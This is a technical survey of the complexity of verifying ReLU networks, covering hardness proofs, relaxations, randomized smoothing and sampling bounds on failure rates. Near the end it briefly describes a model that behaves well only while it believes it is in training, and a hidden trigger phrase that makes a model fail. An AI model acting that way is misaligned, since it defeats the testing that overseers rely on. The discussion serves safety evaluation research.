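The conversion of 3-SAT formulas into networks uses one input per variable, so larger formulas need more inputs. In the clique construction, the number of inputs depends only on the number of colours. A graph with a million nodes in three colours becomes a network with three inputs, because one real number can encode any node of a given colour. Since the number of inputs does not grow with the graph, the proof can show how the cost depends on dimension. As in the NP-hardness proofs, the problem stays hard when each unit has only a few small weights. It also stays hard when all the constants are zero, though the construction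 then needs one extra input.

### What ETH rules out

W-hardness excludes running times of f(d) · N^c, but it would still allow an exponent such as √d. Under ETH, Froese and colleagues exclude those too. They prove two bounds for the question of whether a network's output is ever positive:

- For every fixed number of layers L ≥ 2, no algorithm runs in time ρ(d) · N^(o(d)), whatever the function ρ.
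- For fixed d, even d = 1, no algorithm runs in time ρ(L) · N^(o(L)), whatever computable function ρ is.

Here o(d) stands for any exponent that grows slower than linearly in d, such as √d or d/log d. Listing the regions takes n^((L−1)d) steps, up to a polynomial factor, so the best possible exponent is of order d when L is fixed and of order L when d is fixed.

Verification is NP-hard even for networks with one input if the number of layers is unlimited, because extra layers can replace extra inputs. The proof encodes many choices as the digits of one number, so that 472 stands for the choices 4, 7 and 2. To read the hundreds digit, a layer adds up nine ramps, one rising from 0 to 1 just before each of 100, 200 and so on up to 900. At 472, four of the ramps equal 1, so the sum is 4. Subtracting 400 leaves 72, from which the next layer reads the 7. About k layers can therefore unpack k choices,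 and a fixed number of further layers can test them.

These two bounds leave a gap when both L and d grow, because both allow a running time of N^(L+d). For L = 11 and d = 10, that exponent is 21, while listing the regions gives an exponent of 100. Froese and colleagues close the gap by dividing the digits among several inputs. Ten inputs with ten digits each can encode a hundred choices, and about ten layers can unpack them all in parallel. If ETH is true, no algorithm runs in time ρ(L, d) · N^(o((L+d)²)) for any computable ρ, so the exponent must grow like the product of d and L when they grow at the same rate.

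Froese and colleagues call the listing algorithm "essentially optimal", but this ignores constant factors in the exponent, which matter a great deal in practice. With 100 units and ten inputs, an algorithm that took n^(d/2) steps would need 10¹⁰ steps, compared with 10²⁰ for the listing algorithm, and ETH doesn't rule it out. They list as an open question whether any algorithm can finish in n^(cd) steps for some c below 1.

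The clique construction itself can't determine the constant, because the network is much larger than the graph. A graph with 100 nodes in ten colours, ten of each, can have 4,500 edges, which gives a network with 13,800 hidden units. Trying every choice of one node per colour takes 10¹⁰ checks, while n^d for the network is 13,800¹⁰, or about 2.5 × 10⁴¹.

### Injectivity of a single layer

These bounds do not apply to every question about networks. A layer is injective if different inputs always give different outputs, which matters when an application must recover the input from the output. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that deciding whether one ReLU layer is injective is coNP-complete, and that under ETH it takes time exponential in the number of units in the worst case. But the problem is fixed-parameter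 tractable with respect to the input dimension d, with a running time of (d+1)^d times a polynomial. For ten inputs, the first factor is 11¹⁰, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁰, however many units the layer has.

Their algorithm relies on an earlier result by Puthawala and colleagues: a layer is injective exactly when, in every region, the units that are on have weight vectors pointing in d independent directions. The algorithm searches for a region where this condition fails. It builds up a list of units that it assumes to be on. If there is an input at which every unit that would add a new direction to the list is off, the search succeeds. Otherwise, at least one of those units is on at every input, and Helly's theorem, a result about intersections of convex sets, guarantees that the algorithm needs to try only d + 1 of them. Each choice adds a new direction, so a branch ends after at most d choices,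 and there are at most (d+1)^d branches. This shortcut doesn't work for checking limits on the output, because units that add no new direction can still change the output.

The advantage disappears with a second hidden layer. To show this, Froese and colleagues take a network f from their hardness proof and add an input t. The new network outputs the original inputs x together with

t − 2 ReLU(t) + 2 ReLU(t − f(x)).

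If f(x) is positive, this expression rises until t = 0, falls until t = f(x) and then rises again, so it takes some values more than once. If f(x) is zero or negative, it always rises. The new network therefore fails to be injective exactly when f has a positive output somewhere, so testing injectivity is at least as hard as verifying f.

### Input-convex networks

In an input-convex network, all weights after the first layer are zero or positive, so the output is a convex function of the input, with a graph that curves upwards like a bowl. Finding the lowest output takes polynomial time, whatever the dimension, so it is easy to verify that the output never falls below a limit.

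Verifying that the output never rises above a limit can still be hard. Soltanalian describes a network that has one input per node of a graph and sums |x − y| over all edges, where x and y are the inputs at the edge's two ends. Two ReLU units can compute each term, and all output weights are 1, so the network is input-convex. For inputs between 0 and 1, its maximum output is the largest number of edges that can cross a split of the nodes into two groups. Computing that number is the NP-hard problem Max-Cut.

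Lipschitz constants of input-convex networks are another mixed case. The constant is the steepest slope of the network in any linear region, and how to measure a slope depends on how we measure changes to the input:

| Size of a change to the input | Cost of the exact constant |
|---|---|
| Sum of the changes to all inputs (L₁) | 2d linear programs |
| Largest change to any one input (L∞) | 2^d linear programs |
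| Ordinary Euclidean distance (L₂) | W[1]-hard in d |

The first two rows come from Froese and colleagues. With ten inputs, they amount to 20 and 1,024 linear programs. *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) proves the third row's result for networks with one hidden layer. It also shows that, under ETH, listing all the regions is essentially optimal for computing the exact Euclidean Lipschitz constant. Several groups independently proved the W[1]-hardness at about the same time, and an automated AI pipeline produced one of the proofs. The result is a practical problem because robustness certificates often use Euclidean distance.

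### Lattice networks

Ferlez and Shoukry found a deeper architecture for which the number of layers does not appear in the exponent. A two-level lattice network computes N linear functions of the input, takes the minimum within each of M groups of them, and outputs the largest of these minima. The correct maximum network is a small example, with the two linear functions x₁ and x₂. The output can switch from one linear function to another only where two of them are equal, so N(N−1)/2 hyperplanes can separate all the regions. Within a region, the linear functions stay in the same order by value, and simple comparisons determine which one the network outputs. For a fixed number of inputs and outputs, the running time is polynomial in N and M, but it includes the factor N^(2d+3).

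In experiments on random lattice networks with two inputs and between 8 and 64 linear functions, the time to list the regions grew polynomially, as predicted. With 64 functions there are 2,016 lines and at most about 2 million regions. The same number of functions with ten inputs could have about 3 × 10²⁶ regions, so the two-input results are weak evidence of how the time grows in higher dimensions. Another experiment tested whether a controlled system would stay within a given set of states. All of the networks failed, which let the search stop early in almost every case, so those times don't measure how long it takes to prove a network safe.

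Converting a deep network to an equivalent lattice network can make it exponentially larger. Some deep networks have a number of different linear functions that is exponential in the number of units, and a lattice network has to store each of these functions separately. Verification time would then be polynomial in that larger size. The conversion isn't always wasteful, though, because a lattice network stores a linear function only once even if it applies in many separate regions. Ferlez and Shoukry state that their theorems relate verification time to the size of the network, not to the complexity of the function it computes.

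### Data near a low-dimensional surface

Researchers often assume that real data lie near a surface of much lower dimension than the input space. For example, most arrays of 784 pixel values look like noise, while handwritten digits may vary in only a few ways. Froese et al. and Das et al. both give this assumption as a reason to study small d. Whether the data's low dimension helps a verifier depends on the property being verified.

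Verification is easier when the property covers only a flat, low-dimensional set of inputs. Suppose we want to prove that brightening an image evenly never changes its label. The brightened images lie on a line in the 784-dimensional input space, and a line crosses each of the digit network's 256 hyperplanes at most once. It therefore passes through at most 257 regions, which a verifier can check almost instantly. With three independent adjustments of this kind, the maximum rises to about 2.8 million regions, and with ten it rises to about 3 × 10¹⁷. The hardness results still apply, with the number of adjustments taking the place of d.

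A curved surface is harder to handle because a linear program can't describe it directly. One could train a second network, a generator, to turn a few numbers into images and then verify the two networks as one, but this adds layers. If a generator with ten inputs feeds a classifier, and each has one hidden layer of 100 units, the combined network has L = 3 and d = 10, for which the first factor is 10⁴⁰. The proof would also cover only images that the generator can produce.

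Low-dimensional data do not reduce the computation needed for neighbourhood checks against an attacker. An attacker who can change every pixel can move the image off the surface where the data lie, so the check has to cover all 784 dimensions. It could still take little computation if the network had few regions near the image. Froese and colleagues say it is unclear which natural assumptions would guarantee this, or whether networks trained on real data satisfy them.

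## Is an approximate answer cheaper?

Exact verification is often more precise than the user needs. If a steering command must stay below 30 degrees, a proof that it never exceeds 25 is good enough, even if the true maximum is 12. A verifier could return an estimate with a known error, or answer "unknown" in hard cases. Small random changes to the weights might also eliminate the hard cases. (Testing a random sample of inputs is a different compromise, because it tolerates some unsafe inputs.) None of these concessions makes verification easy in the worst case, but a few special problems require much less computation.

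### Estimating the maximum output

An algorithm approximates a positive maximum within a factor α if its answer is at least 1/α of the true maximum and no more than the true maximum. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, however large α is.

For example, the clique network with three colours has a maximum output of 6 if there is a clique and at most 5 otherwise. If we subtract 5 from the output, the maximum becomes 1 if there is a clique and at most 0 otherwise. An estimate of this new maximum within a factor of a million is then at least 0.000001 if there is a clique and at most 0 if there isn't, so its sign gives the exact answer. We can do the same with any limit on the output by subtracting it from the network's last constant.

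Froese, Grillo and Skutella had already proved that this kind of approximation is NP-hard. Froese and colleagues add that their lower bounds in terms of the input dimension d also hold for an approximate answer.

Estimating a network's maximum output can still be hard when the error is measured in absolute terms. Measuring it this way avoids the objection that the argument only works because the subtraction puts the threshold exactly at zero. In the network that Soltanalian builds from a 3-SAT formula, the maximum output is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true together from formulas in which at most 90% can. For m clauses, the maximum output is m/3 for the first kind and at most 0.3m for the second. With 600 clauses, these values are 200 and at most 180. A polynomial-time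 estimate with a guaranteed error below m/60, which is 10 in this example, would distinguish the two kinds and therefore imply P = NP.

Håstad's theorem holds for every percentage above 87.5%, or 7/8. If each clause has three different variables, a random assignment makes it true with probability 7/8, so some assignment makes at least 525 of the 600 clauses true. The maximum output is therefore between 175 and 200, so an algorithm that prints 175 without reading the weights is within a factor of 8/7. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a smaller constant factor.

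### Estimating the Lipschitz constant

The safe radius in a Lipschitz certificate is inversely proportional to the Lipschitz constant. An estimate twice the true constant halves the radius, while one that is 10% too high reduces it by only about 9%. A good approximation would therefore be almost as useful as the exact value.

For networks with two hidden layers, approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is NP-hard, and Froese and colleagues prove that it is also W[1]-hard in d. They pass the output of the hard one-layer network through one more ReLU unit. If the original output is never positive, the new network returns 0 everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. If the original output is positive somewhere, the new output rises from 0, so the constant is positive. An estimate within any factor distinguishes these cases.

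This trick doesn't work with a single hidden layer, because a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether such a network returns 0 everywhere. Computing the exact constant is still NP-hard. The proof adds an input that shifts all the others together, so the network is steepest where every spike rises at once. For three colours, the steepest slope is at least 288 if there is a clique and at most 280 if there isn't. These numbers differ by less than 3%, and the relative gap shrinks as the number of colours grows, so the proof doesn't rule out a rough estimate.

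For input-convex networks with one hidden layer and few inputs, estimating the Euclidean constant roughly takes much less computation than finding it exactly. A randomized algorithm by Shenmaier, cited by Froese and colleagues, gets within a fraction ε of the true value with a probability of about 63%. The number of steps it takes is (1 + 2/ε)^d times a polynomial, where d is the number of inputs. With a 10% error, the first factor is 9,261 for three inputs and about 1.7 × 10¹³ for ten. With a 50% error, it is about 10 million for ten inputs. The number of hidden units affects only the polynomial.

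Froese and colleagues describe another randomized method. It first replaces the hidden units with a smaller set, of order d log d / ε² units, that computes nearly the same function up to a linear term. It then lists the possible slopes of the smaller network.

A safety certificate should not depend on an algorithm that sometimes underestimates the constant. In 2026, Cao and colleagues published a deterministic algorithm that avoids this problem. Its running time is a function of d, times ε^(−(d−1)/2), times a polynomial. With ten inputs and an error of 10%, the middle factor is about 32,000. They also show that, under ETH, the exponent of 1/ε must grow in proportion to d, so high accuracy still requires a lot of computation when there are many inputs.

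### Estimating the safe radius

The safe radius of an input is the distance to the nearest counterexample, measured here as the sum of the absolute changes to the input's coordinates. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a certified radius within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the true one, where n is the number of units. This factor is about 9 for n = 10,000. Because it grows with n, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the true radius for networks of every size, under the same assumption.

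The proof uses set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible so that together they contain every element. Take the elements 1 to 5 and the sets A = {1, 2, 3}, B = {3, 4}, C = {4, 5} and D = {2, 5}. The smallest cover is A and C. The network has one input per set, and all inputs start at 0. For each input u, two ReLU units compute

t(u) = −ReLU(¼ − u) + ReLU(u − ¾),

which is −¼ at u = 0, zero between ¼ and ¾, and ¼ at u = 1. For each element, the network takes the largest t among the sets that contain it, and it outputs the smallest of these five values. The output is therefore positive only if every element is in some set whose input is above ¾. The smallest change that achieves this raises the inputs for A and C to just above ¾, so the safe radius is 1.5. With d sets, the network uses 1/d in place of ¼, and the radius is (1 − 1/d) times the size of the smallest cover. A good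 estimate of the radius is then a good estimate of the cover, which is known to be hard to compute.

Weng and colleagues don't say how many layers this takes. If we compute each maximum and minimum by comparing values in pairs, as in Bollig's maximum network, the depth grows logarithmically with the number of values. In the proof, n is the number of elements. If we instead count all the network's units, the hard ratio still grows logarithmically, but with a smaller constant.

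The clique construction, which needs only one hidden layer, gives a stronger result. If the graph has no clique, the network (with 5 subtracted) has no counterexample at any distance. If the graph has a clique, the network has a counterexample at a distance we can calculate in advance. A verifier whose radius was always within some known factor of the true one, however large, could therefore be used to determine whether the graph has a clique. In the set-cover proof, the network always has a counterexample, because setting every input to 1 makes the output positive. That proof therefore shows that estimating the distance is hard even when we know a counterexample exists.

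### Interval bounds

Most incomplete verifiers compute a number that the output provably never exceeds. They answer "safe" if this number is below the limit and "unknown" otherwise. The simplest method propagates intervals through the network. Consider this network with two hidden units, for inputs between 0 and 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂).

It computes the larger of the two inputs, so its true maximum is 1. (Bollig's version has a third unit because it also accepts negative inputs.) Interval propagation gives these bounds:

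1. x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1.
2. ReLU(x₁ − x₂) therefore lies between 0 and 1.
3. ReLU(x₂) also lies between 0 and 1.
4. The output lies between 0 and 2.

The upper bound of 2 is twice the true maximum. Reaching it would require x₂ = 0 in the first unit and x₂ = 1 in the second, but the intervals don't capture that both units use the same x₂. If the safety limit is 1.2, this verifier returns "unknown" even though the network is safe.

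### Convex relaxations

A convex relaxation keeps some of the lost information by replacing each ReLU with linear inequalities. Suppose a unit's weighted sum z lies between l < 0 and u > 0. Its output y then satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities describe a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the bent graph of the ReLU function. A unit that can't switch needs no relaxation. The verifier maximizes the output subject to all the inequalities by solving a single linear program, so it doesn't have to try different activation patterns.

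In the example, the first unit has l = −1 and u = 1, so its output is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The second unit is always active and outputs x₂. Their sum is therefore at most (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which gives an upper bound of 1.5. This is better than 2 but still too high, because at x₁ = x₂ = 1 the triangle allows the first unit to output ½, while its true output is ReLU(0) = 0.

Weng and colleagues bound the ReLU graph between two parallel lines, which lets them carry bounds through the network with matrix products instead of solving a linear program. On small networks, their certified radii were two to three times smaller than the exact ones. On larger digit classifiers with 1,024 units per layer, they could not compute the exact radius, so they compared the certified radius with the smallest successful attack, measuring distance by the largest change to any pixel. The attack was about 4 times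 larger than the certified radius for two layers, 7 times for three and 16 times for four. The exact radius lies between the two, so these ratios are upper limits on how far the certified radius falls short. For the networks with two and three layers, they could also solve linear programs, which gave certified radii only about 10% larger.

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested whether better optimization could close the gap between what verifiers can prove and what attacks can break. They showed that the existing verifiers based on linear relaxations all fit into one framework, and spent more than 22 CPU-years computing the best bounds the framework allows for ReLU networks. These bounds did not significantly narrow the gap on image classifiers trained either normally or for robustness. They concluded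 that methods of this type face an inherent barrier. This rests on experiments with particular networks, and part of the gap could be due to attacks that missed a counterexample.

Such relaxations also have proven limits. Loose bounds on one network might not matter if another network computed the same function and had exact bounds, since engineers can train networks to be easy to certify. But earlier work had shown that for some convex, piecewise linear functions of a single input, no ReLU network has exact interval bounds. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that more precise relaxations allow exact bounds for more functions of one input. It also proves that with several inputs, even the most precise single-neuron relaxations are not enough to express the class of convex, monotone, piecewise linear functions with exact bounds.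 This class includes the maximum of two numbers. Froese and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper on this subject by Mao and colleagues.

The theorem does not apply to verifiers that go beyond such relaxations. We can get the exact maximum in the example by treating x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ ≤ x₂ separately, since the output is x₁ in one case and x₂ in the other. But splitting every unit that can switch makes the search exponential again.

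A tighter relaxation of the unit also works here. The triangle depends only on the range of x₁ − x₂, not the individual values of x₁ and x₂. For inputs between 0 and 1, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is never more than 1 − x₂. Adding the second unit's output, x₂, gives an upper bound of exactly 1. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops inequalities of this kind for single units and reports that a fast verifier using them outperforms the strongest possible verifier that uses only triangles.

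Relaxations can't keep getting tighter without more computation, however. The tightest convex relaxation of a whole network has the same maximum as the network itself, so maximizing over it is no easier than exact verification. Unless P = NP, Håstad's theorem also implies that every polynomial-time verifier has networks on which its upper bound is at least 11% too high. On Soltanalian's networks, a sound upper bound must be at least m/3 whenever all m clauses can be true together. If it were always below m/3 when at most 90% of them can be true, the verifier could distinguish the two kinds of formula in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

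### Random noise in the weights

An exact answer about a slightly altered network is an approximate answer about the original, so we might hope that altering the weights at random makes verification easier. Soltanalian's theorem on noisy weights belongs to smoothed analysis, the study of running times averaged over such noise. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng used it to explain why the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, is fast in practice even though it takes exponential time on some specially constructed programs.

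The theorem rules out a similar rescue for exact ReLU verification, unless NP is contained in BPP. Its proof represents a clause whose terms have the values a, b and c by

⅔ [ReLU(a − ½) + ReLU(b − ½) + ReLU(c − ½)] − ReLU((a + b + c)/3 − ⅓).

The first three units reward true terms, and the last one removes the extra reward when more than one term is true:

| True terms | Reward | Subtracted | Clause value |
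|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| 2 | ⅔ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| 3 | 1 | ⅔ | ⅓ |

Three variables can form eight different clauses, because each variable can appear with or without "not". In a formula containing all eight, every assignment makes exactly one clause false. For example, (0, 0, 0) violates only "x₁ or x₂ or x₃". The network's output is therefore 7 × ⅓ = 7/3 at every assignment. Inputs between 0 and 1 give no higher output, and at (½, ½, ½) the output is −4/3. If a second copy of one of the other clauses replaces "x₁ or x₂ or x₃", the input (0, 0, 0) satisfies all eight, and the maximum is 8/3. Both networks have 32 ReLU units. With a safety limit of 2.5, the first network is safe by a margin of 1/6, and the second is unsafe by the same margin.

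Noise can easily change the verdict for one such block, so the proof puts q copies side by side, each with its own three inputs, and adds up their outputs. The margin grows to q/6. The average effect of the noise also grows in proportion to q, but its random fluctuations grow only like √q. If the noise is small enough, the margin exceeds its total effect more reliably as q grows. In a simulation with noise of standard deviation 0.042, the verdict stayed the same in 69.5% of cases for one block and in 99.1% for 128 blocks. With a standard deviation of 0.063, a systematic shift in the maximum prevented this improvement.

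The margin has to grow with the network. When Soltanalian used 128 blocks but made the verdict depend on only one of them, the noise level at which the proof's guarantee still held fell from about 0.001 to less than 0.00001. This is why the theorem needs Håstad's result. An ordinary unsatisfiable formula might have an assignment that violates only one of thousands of clauses, leaving a tiny margin. Each of Håstad's formulas is either satisfiable or has at least a tenth of its clauses violated by every assignment. This puts the maximum output at least m/60, or about 0.017m, above or below the safety limit. Noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ moves the output by less than this margin, at most about 0.009m on average.

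A fast exact verifier for noisy networks would therefore solve 3-SAT. We would build the network for a formula, add the noise ourselves and run the verifier for up to 100 times its expected running time. If it returns "unsafe", we declare the formula satisfiable. Timeouts, verdicts changed by the noise and small errors in generating the noise would together cause about 2% of runs to fail, well below the one-third error rate that BPP allows.

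This is a single-author technical report by Soltanalian, dated July 2026. Soltanalian states that language models contributed substantially to exploring and checking the proof, designing the experiments and drafting the text, and thanks Vincent Froese for feedback. The expression for the maximum output is easy to check by hand in small cases. Soltanalian also compared its values with those from an optimization program on 18 random formulas, whose networks had between 72 and 188 ReLU units, and they agreed up to rounding error.

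In the theorem, the noise does not change the permitted inputs or the safety limit. The result does not rule out polynomial-time verifiers when the number of inputs is fixed, when few units can switch, or when training itself creates wide safety margins.

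## How many runs does it take to bound the rate of unsafe outputs?

If a few unsafe inputs are tolerable, much of the difficulty described so far can be avoided. A verifier can run the network on random inputs and bound its failure rate, the probability that a random input gives an unsafe output, instead of proving that no counterexample exists. This needs only a black-box verifier, which can run the network but not read its weights. Lower bounds for black-box verifiers don't depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption, because extra computing power can't make up for the information these verifiers lack.

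### The 3/p rule

If a network has failure rate p, then n independent runs are all safe with probability (1 − p)^n, which is about e^(−pn) when p is small. We can rule out a failure rate of p or more at 95% confidence once this probability is at most 5%, which takes n = ln 20 / p runs, or about 3/p. For a failure rate of one in a million, that is about three million runs without a failure.

The 95% confidence level means that a network with a failure rate of p or more passes the test at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that a network that passes has a failure rate below p, which also depends on how common bad networks were among those tested.

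Raising the confidence to 99.9% increases the number of runs from 3/p to only 6.9/p. Allowing one failure instead raises it from 3/p to 4.7/p. A network that only just meets the standard will usually fail the test. With three million runs and no failures allowed, a network with a true rate of one in two million passes only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of one in ten million passes 74% of the time.

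The formula doesn't depend on the network's size or number of inputs. For the small digit network, three million forward passes take about 6 × 10¹¹ multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in under a second. Because the runs are independent, many processors can share them.

The rule requires many runs when a system has many users. To show that a network will fail less than once on average in N uses, we must rule out a failure rate of 1/N, which takes 3N runs, three times as many as the deployment itself. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, note that people query language models billions of times a day.

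### Why no black-box test needs fewer runs

A flawed network can give the same outputs as a perfectly safe one except on a set of inputs with total probability p. All n random inputs miss this set with probability (1 − p)^n, in which case the verifier sees the same results from both networks. A verifier that always approves the safe network must then approve the flawed one too. Keeping the probability of this mistake at 5% takes the same 3/p runs, so the simple test is optimal. Even a verifier that may reject half of all perfectly safe networks needs 2.3/p runs.

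Choosing the inputs deliberately doesn't help in the worst case. Suppose there are a billion equally likely inputs, and an adversary picks a thousand at random and makes them unsafe. However the verifier chooses its queries, each new one has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding an unsafe input. Real networks can be easier to test, because the score of an unsafe output may rise as the input gets closer to a failure, and a search can follow the rising score toward it.

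### When the inputs change

The bound applies only to the distribution of inputs used in the test. Suppose a language model produces an unsafe output whenever, and only when, a request contains a certain phrase, and the phrase appears in one in ten billion inputs from the test distribution. The model will almost certainly pass three million runs. If an attacker discovers the phrase and puts it in every request, the failure rate will be 100%.

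We can still bound the failure rate after the input distribution shifts if we know how large the shift can be. If no input becomes more than c times as likely as before, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of c. To keep it below one in a thousand when c can be as large as a million, we need to rule out a rate of one in a billion before the shift, which takes three billion runs. If an attacker can choose any input, c has no such limit.

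Angell and colleagues found that rewording a harmful request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, consider a harder case, in which a model looks for signs of whether it is still in training and behaves well only if it is. They suggest testing the model on a distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input a nonzero probability. The probability of a failure may then be far too small to measure by random sampling, so this approach needs a better way to estimate it.

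### Covering every input

Random testing can't prove that a network has no unsafe inputs. After any finite number of queries, some values of the first input remain untested, and three ReLU units can produce a narrow spike at one of them, as in the clique construction. Digital inputs are finite in number, but a black-box verifier would still have to try them all, because the network could fail on any input left untested. For images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 grey levels, there are 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible inputs.

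A known Lipschitz constant makes a proof possible. Suppose a network's input is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and its output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, measured by the largest change to any of those numbers. If a run gives an output more than 0.05 below the safety limit, every input within 0.05 of the one tested must also be safe. These inputs form a cube with sides of length 0.1. The input space holds 10^d such cubes, so a verifier can prove the network safe by running it once at the centre of each cube, provided every output is more than 0.05 below the limit.

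In the worst case, the verifier can't use fewer runs. Suppose every run gives an output exactly 0.05 below the limit. If none of the runs falls in one of the cubes, the network could have a spike there that reaches the limit at the centre and falls back to its usual value at the faces. Its slope would be 1, which the Lipschitz constant allows. The verifier therefore needs at least one run in every cube: 1,000 for three inputs, 10¹⁰ for ten and 10⁷⁸⁴ for the digit network. For d inputs, a Lipschitz constant L and a safety margin m, the number is about (L/2m)^d.

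A neighbourhood small enough to fit inside one cube needs only one run, which is why the Lipschitz check takes a single forward pass. But a black-box verifier can't determine the Lipschitz constant from its queries, because a steep slope can lie between them, just as a spike can. It has to get the constant from someone who has read the weights, or smooth the network.

### Randomized smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) takes the second approach. Its smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and returns the label the original network is most likely to give the noisy image. A small change to the image barely affects the distribution of its noisy copies, so each label's probability changes gradually, however erratic the original network is. Smoothing therefore provides the missing Lipschitz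 property, but the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

If the original network gives the top label with probability at least p, where p > ½, then no change to the image shorter than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's label. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so noise with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of about 1.16.

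To prove this, Cohen and colleagues look for the network whose top label loses probability fastest as the image moves. This network has a flat boundary between two labels, perpendicular to the movement. If the top label has probability p, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. Moving the image that far puts half the noisy copies on each side, so the two labels tie. Since such a network is possible, a larger radius cannot be certified from these probabilities alone.

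No one can compute p exactly for a large network, so the verifier estimates it for each image as follows:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and choose the most common label.
2. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count how often it gives that label.
3. Calculate a lower limit for p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above ½, use it to calculate the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

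Using new copies in step 2 ensures that the choice of label doesn't bias the estimate.

The number of runs limits the radius even if every copy gets the same label. After n such runs, the lower limit for p is 0.001^(1/n), by the same calculation as the 3/p rule. For 100,000 runs this is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. (Cohen and colleagues round this to 4σ.)

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Largest certified radius |
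|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3σ |

More noise also increases the radius, but it makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet photographs, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% correctly, and 49% were both correct and certified to a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, it labelled 44% correctly, and 12% had a certified radius of 3. A change of length 1 could alter one pixel by 255 brightness levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

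Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, which is too slow for most uses at inference time. Predicting the smoothed label without certifying a radius took 100 runs and 0.15 seconds, but the classifier then abstained on 12% of images. Later methods use fewer runs. Zargarbashi and colleagues used 2,000 per image, which would allow a radius of up to 2.7σ at the confidence level that Cohen and colleagues chose. This fiftyfold reduction in computation lowers the maximum radius by less than a third. Zargarbashi and colleagues also have a single-run version, but its guarantee holds only on average over inputs.

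Each certificate from Cohen and colleagues covers one image and has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a system that issues a million of them could issue up to about a thousand incorrect ones.

### Counting unsafe inputs exactly

When the number of possible inputs is finite, a verifier could try to count exactly how many are unsafe. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that this task is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems in which one counts the solutions to an NP problem, and a #P-complete problem is as hard as any in the class.

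The one-layer network of Sälzer and Lange shows why counting unsafe inputs is hard. The formula (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) is true for six of the eight possible assignments, the exceptions being (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The network for this formula reaches its maximum of 1.5 at exactly six inputs. If we call an output of 1.5 unsafe, counting the unsafe inputs amounts to counting the formula's satisfying assignments, a standard #P-complete problem.

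Counting is at least as hard as ordinary verification, because a network is safe exactly when the count is zero. It is probably much harder. Seinosuke Toda proved that a polynomial-time algorithm for a #P-complete problem would make every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, which extends NP and coNP, solvable in polynomial time.

Users rarely need an exact count. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 random runs are enough to estimate any network's unsafe share to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. Smaller shares need more runs for the same relative accuracy. If one input in a million is unsafe, it takes about 100 million runs to reduce the typical error to 10% of the true value. As with a network's maximum output, a polynomial-time method that guaranteed a fixed relative accuracy in every case would solve NP-complete problems.

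Some practical algorithms fall between these extremes. According to *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an approximate counter from the 2023 work gives bounds that hold with a stated probability, in a fraction of the time an exact count takes. Marzari's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, also covers methods for finding whole regions of safe inputs with probabilistic guarantees.

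### Does reading the weights beat sampling?

The 3/p bound doesn't apply to a white-box verifier, which can read the weights. *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 post by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives a simple example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If we can tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, we can estimate each probability separately and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. This takes about three million runs, compared with 10¹⁸ for direct sampling. But if the conditions aren't independent, the estimate can be far too low. If they always occur together, for example, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher.

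Wu and Hilton, who also worked at ARC, tested whether this kind of advantage exists in real language models, using three small ones with one, two and four layers. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. These models always output the highest-scoring token. Wu and Hilton generated random inputs of eight types, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words, and asked how often a model would output a particular rare token. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and measured those probabilities with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) runs.

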